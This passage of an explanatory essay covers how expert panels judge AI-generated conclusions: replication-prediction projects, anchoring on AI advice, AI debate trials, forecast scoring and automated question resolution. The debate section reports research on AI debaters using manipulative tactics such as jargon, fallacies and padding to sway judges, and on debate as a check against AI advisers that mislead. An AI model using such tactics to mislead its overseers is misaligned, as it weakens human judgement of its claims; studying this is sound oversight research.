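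### Predicting which findings will replicate

One of the largest tests of these procedures comes from SCORE, a US defence research programme on the credibility of social and behavioural science. It involved 865 researchers and claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Researchers used new data to repeat studies from 164 of the papers, and 49% of those 164 papers replicated by the most common criterion.

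Two projects had people predict which claims would replicate. The repliCATS project ran group discussions under the IDEA protocol and combined the final estimates mathematically. Replication Markets paid participants for accuracy in surveys and in prediction markets, where they traded assets whose value depended on the replication results.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that Replication Markets and repliCATS covered 3,000 papers, but the researchers could check the predictions against only 37 high-powered replications. Replication Markets classified a median of 73% of these 37 claims correctly (range 68–76%), and repliCATS a median of 68% (range 59–78%). If a method's true accuracy were 70%, its result on 37 claims would typically vary by 7 or 8 percentage points by chance, so neither method is clearly better.

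The two methods tied on another measure. Given a randomly chosen claim that replicated and one that didn't, each method had about a 76% chance of assigning the higher probability to the one that replicated. Discussion without a market did about as well on this measure as trading for money. The comparison doesn't show how much discussion or payment helped, because that would require a group with neither.

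The success rates of 76% and 78% in the Center for Open Science's announcement come from each method's best-performing metric. Picking the best metric after seeing the results makes a method look better than it is. The repliCATS team's software offers 29 ways to combine answers, according to the R Consortium's *Introducing {aggreCAT}*, so a convenor should choose one before knowing the outcomes.

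Other results suggest that accuracy depends heavily on which claims are judged. In an earlier repliCATS validation study, accuracy was 84%. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) found lower accuracy. After discussion, experienced participants classified 61% of the tested claims correctly and beginners 69%, but the difference was not significant.

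*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found that replication outcomes had a correlation of 0.43 with market prices and 0.26 with average survey answers. The survey correlation could be due to chance. The paper concluded that repeating a study is much more informative about its credibility than a forecast is. Forecasts may still help researchers decide which studies to repeat first.

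SCORE also tested three AI systems designed to predict human experts' assessments. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that they couldn't distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't. These systems come from a programme that began in 2019, so their results are weak evidence of what current AI models can do. In a separate public contest that the Center for Open Science describes, none of the ten teams in the first round beat the Brier score of 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. In the second round, the best model from each of 15 teams beat it, though that is a low standard.

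### Recording a view before seeing the machine's

When a panellist has recorded an answer before seeing the machine's, the convenor can measure the machine's influence with a figure called the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (machine's answer − first answer)

If a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in an image are cancerous, the AI estimates 50%, and the pathologist settles on 40%, the pathologist has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. This weight is sensible if the two are equally accurate and make independent errors. If their errors are independent but the AI's error variance is a quarter of the pathologist's, the best weight is 0.8, so moving halfway is too small an adjustment.

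In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's help. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led an expert to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The AI's estimates influenced the final answers almost as much as the experts' own first estimates did, and their influence grew under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

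Recording an answer before seeing the AI's may not make an expert's final answer more accurate. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared both orders with 70 clinicians. Some saw a diagnosis from a customised GPT-4 before giving their own, and the others gave theirs first.

Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did. Clinicians who went first averaged 75% before they saw the AI's answer. The 3-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. The AI alone averaged 87%, so clinicians who kept their own answers would often have lost accuracy. Unlike some trials of automation bias, this one didn't plant errors in the AI's advice,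 and a clinician's own first answer should matter more when the AI is wrong.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer may make people harder to persuade, whether the AI is right or wrong. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people most when shown before the reviews, and often changed nobody's mind when shown after them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% when they were most confident. That analysis covered only 27 participants, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

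The AI can also anchor on the panellist's answer. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answer. Even so, in a sample of cases where it could see that answer, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched cases where it couldn't. A convenor who wants two independent opinions should therefore keep the panellist's answer out of the AI's prompt.

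The safest approach is probably to keep the answers panellists gave before seeing the AI's and combine them with the AI's by formula, with a weight based on how accurate the AI has been on similar questions. Panellists can still revise their answers after seeing the AI's, but if the convenor uses only the revised answers, the AI's errors can enter the result through every panellist's judgement.

### Hearing two AI systems argue

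A second AI can help panellists resist a wrong answer from the first by arguing against it. In a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about a text. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. By 2024, researchers had found that AI judges with the same information as the debaters often did just as well by answering directly.

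Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether AI debate helps people with strong views judge factual claims. They recruited 68 participants, half of whom accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and half sceptical of it. Each participant recorded a view on a claim, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy assigned to argue one side, which was correct about half the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

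Much of the harm from the single adviser came from persuading participants to abandon correct answers. When it argued against a participant who was right, the participant ended up wrong about half the time. In a debate, by contrast, the participant always hears an argument for the correct answer.

A single adviser that is usually right would do better than the one in this experiment. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that participants finished with the correct answer about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, an adviser right more than about 70% of the time would produce more correct answers than debate. Many AI systems are right more often than that on some questions, so debate seems most useful when a convenor doesn't know how reliable the AI is or suspects it may be trying to mislead.

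#### Larger trials in 2026

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after hearing from a single adviser. Claude Opus 4.5 played both the debaters and the adviser.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group began below 50% accuracy, the level expected from guessing, so guessing again would also have improved its score. The final 9-point gap between the two groups could also be due to chance, since each had fewer than a hundred people. Rahman and colleagues' comparison is easier to interpret because their two conditions began at almost the same accuracy, though each participant judged several claims.

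Discussion did not improve the judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% among those who discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate. When Carro and colleagues instead combined the judges' private answers by confidence-weighted vote, groups were right 65.3% of the time. These judges weren't experts and talked for at most ten minutes, so specialists with more to tell each other might gain more from discussion. Still, the result supports the IDEA protocol's rule that panellists answer privately and their answers are combined by formula.

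Requiring agreement reduced the accuracy of panels of AI judges from 49.0% to 44.0% in an experiment by Carro and colleagues. Each panel consisted of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different background beliefs, some true and some false. After debating, copies in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time if the panel had to agree, compared with 25.1% if it could remain divided. People may yield less easily than copies of one model, but a convenor who needs a single verdict should still let panellists record their dissent.

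#### Rhetoric and its effect on judges

Debate helps only if judges respond to evidence more than to style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI debates about detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side also used a manipulative tactic: early anchoring, logical fallacies, professional jargon or sheer length. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

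The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four tactics were similar, but none was statistically significant by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical jargon or padding may have less effect. But an AI system trained to win debates could discover stronger tactics.

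The experiment doesn't show that debate is worse than a single adviser, who can use the same tactics without an opponent to point them out. It also doesn't show what happens when both sides use them, though the effects might partly cancel. None of these debate experiments used specialists judging work in their own field. Before relying on debate, a convenor could test a panel with debates about proofs with known flaws, where the debater defending the flawed proof uses jargon in half of the debates. If panellists accept more flawed proofs when the debater uses jargon, the convenor could have a neutral editor rewrite both sides' arguments in plain language before the panel sees them.

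## Scoring the experts once the answer is known

Only outcomes can show which of these procedures produces better judgements. Scoring compares panellists' recorded answers with what later became known. It needs a dated record of every answer, a rule the convenor set in advance for resolving each question, and outcomes for a fair sample of the questions.

Scoring requires a dated record of each prediction, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. It also requires a fixed rule for what counts as success. Without one, a panellist who gave an 80% chance to "someone will improve the attack" can count any small advance. A fair sample of questions is usually the hardest requirement to meet, because questions that are quick or cheap to settle are scored first, and a panel may be better or worse at those than at the rest.

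### Rewards, feedback and weights

A convenor can use scores to reward panellists, to show them their mistakes, or to decide whose answers should count for more.

A reward can improve answers only if panellists know about it before they answer. Accuracy prizes improved forecasts in the 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues. The prizes needn't be large to attract entrants. Humans in a 2026 contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus shared only $5,000, in proportion to their points, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The contest had hundreds of entrants, so most presumably entered for interest or standing.

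Feedback can reveal a large error fairly quickly. Suppose a referee gives each of 20 proofs a 90% chance of being correct, and only 14 hold up. A well-calibrated referee would do that badly or worse about 1% of the time, so this one should probably state lower probabilities in future.

There is less evidence that forecasters improve when they see their scores. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes two mistakes in his own forecasts of AI progress. He often placed his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one. He also treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%, when it was closer to a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd says his forecasts were more accurate after he corrected both mistakes. This is one person's account, but the lessons are specific enough to apply to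 later forecasts.

AI forecasters can get far more practice, because their developers can change their instructions and run them again on the same past questions.

The evidence for weighting is stronger. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Most superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% of an earlier tournament. Their advantage lasted into later years, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

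Metaculus also runs contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. In the spring 2026 round, the organisers chose the ten best bots on questions that only bots answered, then compared them with ten professionals on 99 other questions, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. They needed separate questions because the leaders on any set owe part of their rank to luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the next round the top ten bots trailed the professionals by only 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08.

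### Research ideas before and after anyone tried them

Two Stanford studies show how much experts' opinions of an idea can change once someone has carried it out. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Forty-nine wrote one idea each for $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best. Seventy-nine reviewed ideas for $25 a review, and 24 did both, though nobody reviewed their own idea.

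A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 candidate ideas on each of seven topics, only about 5% of them unique, and then ranked them. A language model rewrote all the human and AI ideas in the same style, and in a small test, experts could no longer tell which were which. Across 298 blind reviews, the researchers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, and perhaps slightly less feasible.

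In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 other researchers carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose topics they knew and received a random idea from those topics, without learning whether it came from a human or an AI. Of the 43 ideas, 19 were human and 24 were from AI. The researchers could change experimental details but not the central method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, rated the papers and code. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

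| Scale | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on all four scales before the projects were carried out, but lower on all four afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every scale. The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It is significant on three of the four scales if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but on none if each of the 43 projects counts as one. The second test is safer because a single failed experiment can lower every review of the same project.

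A harsher second panel can't explain the result by itself, because it would have marked down the human ideas just as much. The researchers may have done poorer work on the AI ideas, but that doesn't seem to be the main cause. Although they spent fewer hours on the AI ideas (94 compared with 113), reviewers rated both sets of projects almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

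Selection may have contributed. The AI ideas were the best-looking of thousands, while each human writer submitted only one. The more candidates there are to choose from, the more likely the winner is to look better than it is.

The early ratings were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would do well. Their correlation with the later ratings was weak in most cases, and moderately negative for excitement about AI ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites Si and colleagues' explanation that reviewers of a proposal often speculate about results that reviewers of a finished project can see.

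The second set of ratings was still a panel's opinion. Experimental results inform a score for effectiveness, but they don't settle how novel or exciting an idea is. Reviewers may also have marked down a good idea because its first trial failed. The comparison is therefore useful, but it measures a less informed panel against a better informed one rather than against the truth.

The studies used a version of Claude from June 2024, so they provide little evidence about whether current models have better ideas than people. Untested ideas are probably still difficult to judge, though.

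Carrying out one idea to learn how it turned out cost about $2,660 in pay, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, while two reviews of a proposal cost $50. Si and colleagues had deliberately chosen a kind of research that needs little computing hardware. A convenor who wants outcomes for drug hypotheses would pay far more and wait years.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts of world events are easier to score because the outcomes become known anyway. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved.

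The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts did no better than superforecasters overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's.

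Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such formulas. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend formula. A convenor should therefore score a simple rule alongside any panel. For proofs, the rule could use the AI system's past success rate as the probability that each proof is correct.

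The experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did. They had given four milestones that AI systems went on to reach an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. One was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual total was 0.01 million.

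The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts are weak evidence that they understood AI better, because general optimism about technology would have produced the same pattern.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger and more frequent survey in June 2025. Its experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, including people with highly cited papers and employees of leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). By the third round, 339 experts had taken part, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

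People who accept such invitations differ from those who don't. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of top AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Giving more weight to underrepresented groups barely changed the overall results, but weighting can only correct for characteristics that the institute measured.

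Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, or about $167 for each survey of five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey. Superforecasters earn half as much and spent 90 minutes per survey.

#### Scores for ranges

The institute adds prizes for accuracy. It scores probabilities by the Brier score and single estimates by their squared error. For many quantities, panellists instead give three values that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below.

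The score for the 25% value is a penalty of 0.75 points for every unit the outcome falls below it, or 0.25 points for every unit the outcome is above it. Suppose a panellist says there is a 25% chance that AI will assist with less than 9% of work hours. The penalty is 0.75 × 4 = 3 points if the outcome is 5%, and 0.25 × 4 = 1 point if the outcome is 13%.

Raising the stated value by a small amount d adds 0.75d to the loss if the outcome is below it and saves 0.25d if the outcome is above it. If F is the panellist's probability that the outcome is below, these effects balance when:

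0.75F = 0.25(1 − F), so F = 0.25

The panellist therefore minimises their expected loss by naming the value they believe has a 25% chance of being too high. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that this incentive can fail if large prizes go only to the top performers.

#### Rules for resolving questions

The rules cover several ways a question could become hard to settle. One question is about the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by certain dates. The answer comes from results published by the research group Epoch AI. If there are no credible results, the institute decides with help from at least three outside experts. The rule also covers changes to the problems and the possibility that a model saw them in training. If no outside data exist for a question, the panel itself may estimate the answer on the resolution date.

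Careful drafting didn't prevent every misunderstanding. The institute dropped a question about AI in school lessons because panellists had interpreted it in opposite ways.

The data used to score forecasts can also be revised. Panellists forecasting AI's share of work hours saw a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version implied about 4.1% for the same period. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the actual figure was 5.7%, so they appear to have underestimated AI use. But if the 5.7% came from the revised series, they overestimated its growth, because they expected use to double and it rose by about 40%. A convenor should record what panellists saw and say in advance how data revisions will affect scores.

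#### How the forecasts turned out

The panel's forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd, who joined the panel that August, reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026. He had formally forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

Forecasters were further off on open mathematical problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027. He writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The median forecast in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was about 2054.

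In a late 2025 survey, the median expert forecast that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports these forecasts. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this was five correct answers out of 15, so one more or one fewer would have moved the score by almost 7 points.

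Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts came closer but still expected it to be too slow, and that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He chose which forecasts to compare, so his comparison is less reliable than scoring every question on a list fixed in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

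### Slow outcomes and early substitutes

Scoring forecasts for 2030 or 2040 early can mislead a convenor. Suppose a panel makes ten forecasts of AI test scores for 2030, of which five will prove too low and five too high. By 2026, AI may already have passed two or three of the low ones. None of the high forecasts can fail before 2030, because AI still has time to reach them. Someone who counts only the settled cases will conclude that the panel always underestimates AI. This problem affects some of Todd's comparisons, including the one with the 2030 FrontierMath forecast, but not his comparisons with forecasts for the end of 2025.

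Questions that resolve first can also be unusual in other ways. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the resolved questions on ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters, are mostly short-term ones based on regularly published data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the concern is reasonable.

A convenor who can't wait for long-term outcomes may use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. The tournament that began in 2022 offers little support for doing so. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on various long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others, so listening only to them would hardly have changed the answer. Nobody knows yet whose long-term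 forecasts were right, so the result doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term forecasting.

Other substitutes for the real outcome, such as a paper's citations or a reviewer's rating, are available sooner but measure something else. A convenor can test a substitute by comparing it with the real outcome on older conclusions where both are known. In the Stanford studies, the ratings of untested ideas would have failed even the easier test of predicting another panel's ratings a year later.

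### Rejected ideas that nobody tests

Panels often decide which conclusions get tested, so their mistakes may never be discovered. Suppose a panel reads 100 AI-generated hypotheses and recommends 30. A laboratory tests those 30 and finds that 18 are true, a success rate of 60%. The panel's visible record would be the same whether 20% or 60% of the 70 rejected hypotheses were true. If 20% (14 hypotheses) were true, the panel chose well. If 60% (42 hypotheses) were true, the laboratory could have done as well by choosing 30 at random.

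The laboratory can tell a skilled panel from an unskilled one by also testing ten randomly chosen rejected hypotheses, which would otherwise go unchecked. It should expect about two of the ten to be true if the panel chose well, and six if the panel had no skill. When the laboratory calculates the panel's overall accuracy, it should count each of these ten results seven times, because each stands for seven rejected hypotheses.

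Panellists also have less reason to be careful when they know that a rejection is final. A panellist who prevents a test by giving the hypothesis a 5% chance can never be shown to be wrong, while one who recommends the test risks a public failure. If some rejected hypotheses are chosen at random and tested, panellists who reject a hypothesis also risk being shown to be wrong.

A convenor can also ask a conditional question, such as "If a laboratory tests this hypothesis, will the result be positive?" Prediction markets refund bets on such questions when the condition isn't met, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains. But laboratories prefer to test promising hypotheses, so a good score on the tested ones doesn't show that the panel was right about the others.

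Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random. If they had carried out only the ideas that reviewers liked best, they could not have learned how the less popular ones would do.

### How many questions separate two forecasters

A forecaster's score on a small number of questions depends mostly on luck. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, note that it takes many questions to distinguish a forecaster who correctly says 70% from one who wrongly says 60%. The number needed can be calculated from the quadratic score.

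Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening. Anna always says 70%, and Ben always says 60%. When an event happens, Anna's loss is 0.09 and Ben's is 0.16, so she gains 0.07 on him. When it doesn't, her loss is 0.49 and his is 0.36, so she falls behind by 0.13. Her average advantage per question is:

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

One outcome can change the difference between their scores by 0.20, twenty times Anna's average advantage. She will be ahead only if more than 65% of the events happen. The table shows how often Ben, the worse forecaster, will have the better score if the events are independent.

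| Questions | Chance that Ben is ahead |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35% |
| 30 | 27% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 300 | 3% |

Many real comparisons use too few questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that an earlier study used only 30 questions to find that a group of AI models rivalled human forecasters. Wilson calculates that if the professionals and the top bots in the summer 2026 contest had been equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed would have appeared 93.5% of the time.

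The events also need to be independent. The four AI milestones in the 2022 tournament weren't, because anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have done badly on all of them. They therefore provide less evidence than four unrelated questions would.

In First Proof's June test, each referee graded at most four solutions, so a referee would need at least 25 such tests to accumulate 100 scored verdicts. A convenor can still look for large errors or score the panel's combined answers. Several projects could also pool their referees' records if they ask for probabilities in the same form.

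### Letting AI settle the questions

AI can reduce the work of keeping long records by writing the questions and finding the answers. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch built a system that drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Other AI agents discarded questions that were ambiguous, trivial or hard to resolve, leaving 1,499 to be resolved between October and December 2025.

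Three copies of an agent running Gemini 3 Pro later searched the web for each answer. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 also gave an answer. A human forecaster then carefully checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, and two questions should have been cancelled because the required data weren't available. Bosse and colleagues estimate an overall error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

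The human check took an average of 13 minutes per question, so resolving all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours. The questions were fairly good. About 3.9% needed cancelling, compared with roughly 8% of the questions people write for Metaculus.

With so many questions, fairly small differences between forecasters became visible. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini had 0.155. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time, and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of samples. On a subset of 500 questions, they also had an AI make forecasts on several smaller questions before the main one. This improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132, but the improvement appeared in only 94.4% of samples.

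Even a low rate of errors in resolving questions can distort the scores of confident forecasters. Suppose a panellist gives 98% to events that happen 98% of the time. The panellist's average loss should be about 0.020, but if the resolver reverses 2% of the answers at random, it nearly doubles to 0.038. For a panellist who correctly says 70%, the same errors raise the loss only from 0.210 to 0.213. A convenor who uses automatic resolution should therefore check by hand the questions on which a confident panellist appears to have been wrong, along with a random sample of the others to find errors in the panellist's favour.

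The resolver's mistakes were partly systematic. It had trouble with databases that require filling in a search form, and with events that did not happen and would have attracted little news coverage even if they had. For example, it wrongly settled a question about whether the US government had added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Adding more copies of the same agent helps little with such questions, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on 100 to 102.

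AI-generated scientific conclusions will often be difficult to resolve. If a search finds no published refutation of a hypothesis, the hypothesis may be right, or nobody may have tested it. The resolution rule should therefore require actual evidence, such as a completed experiment or a checked proof, and leave the question open if there is none.
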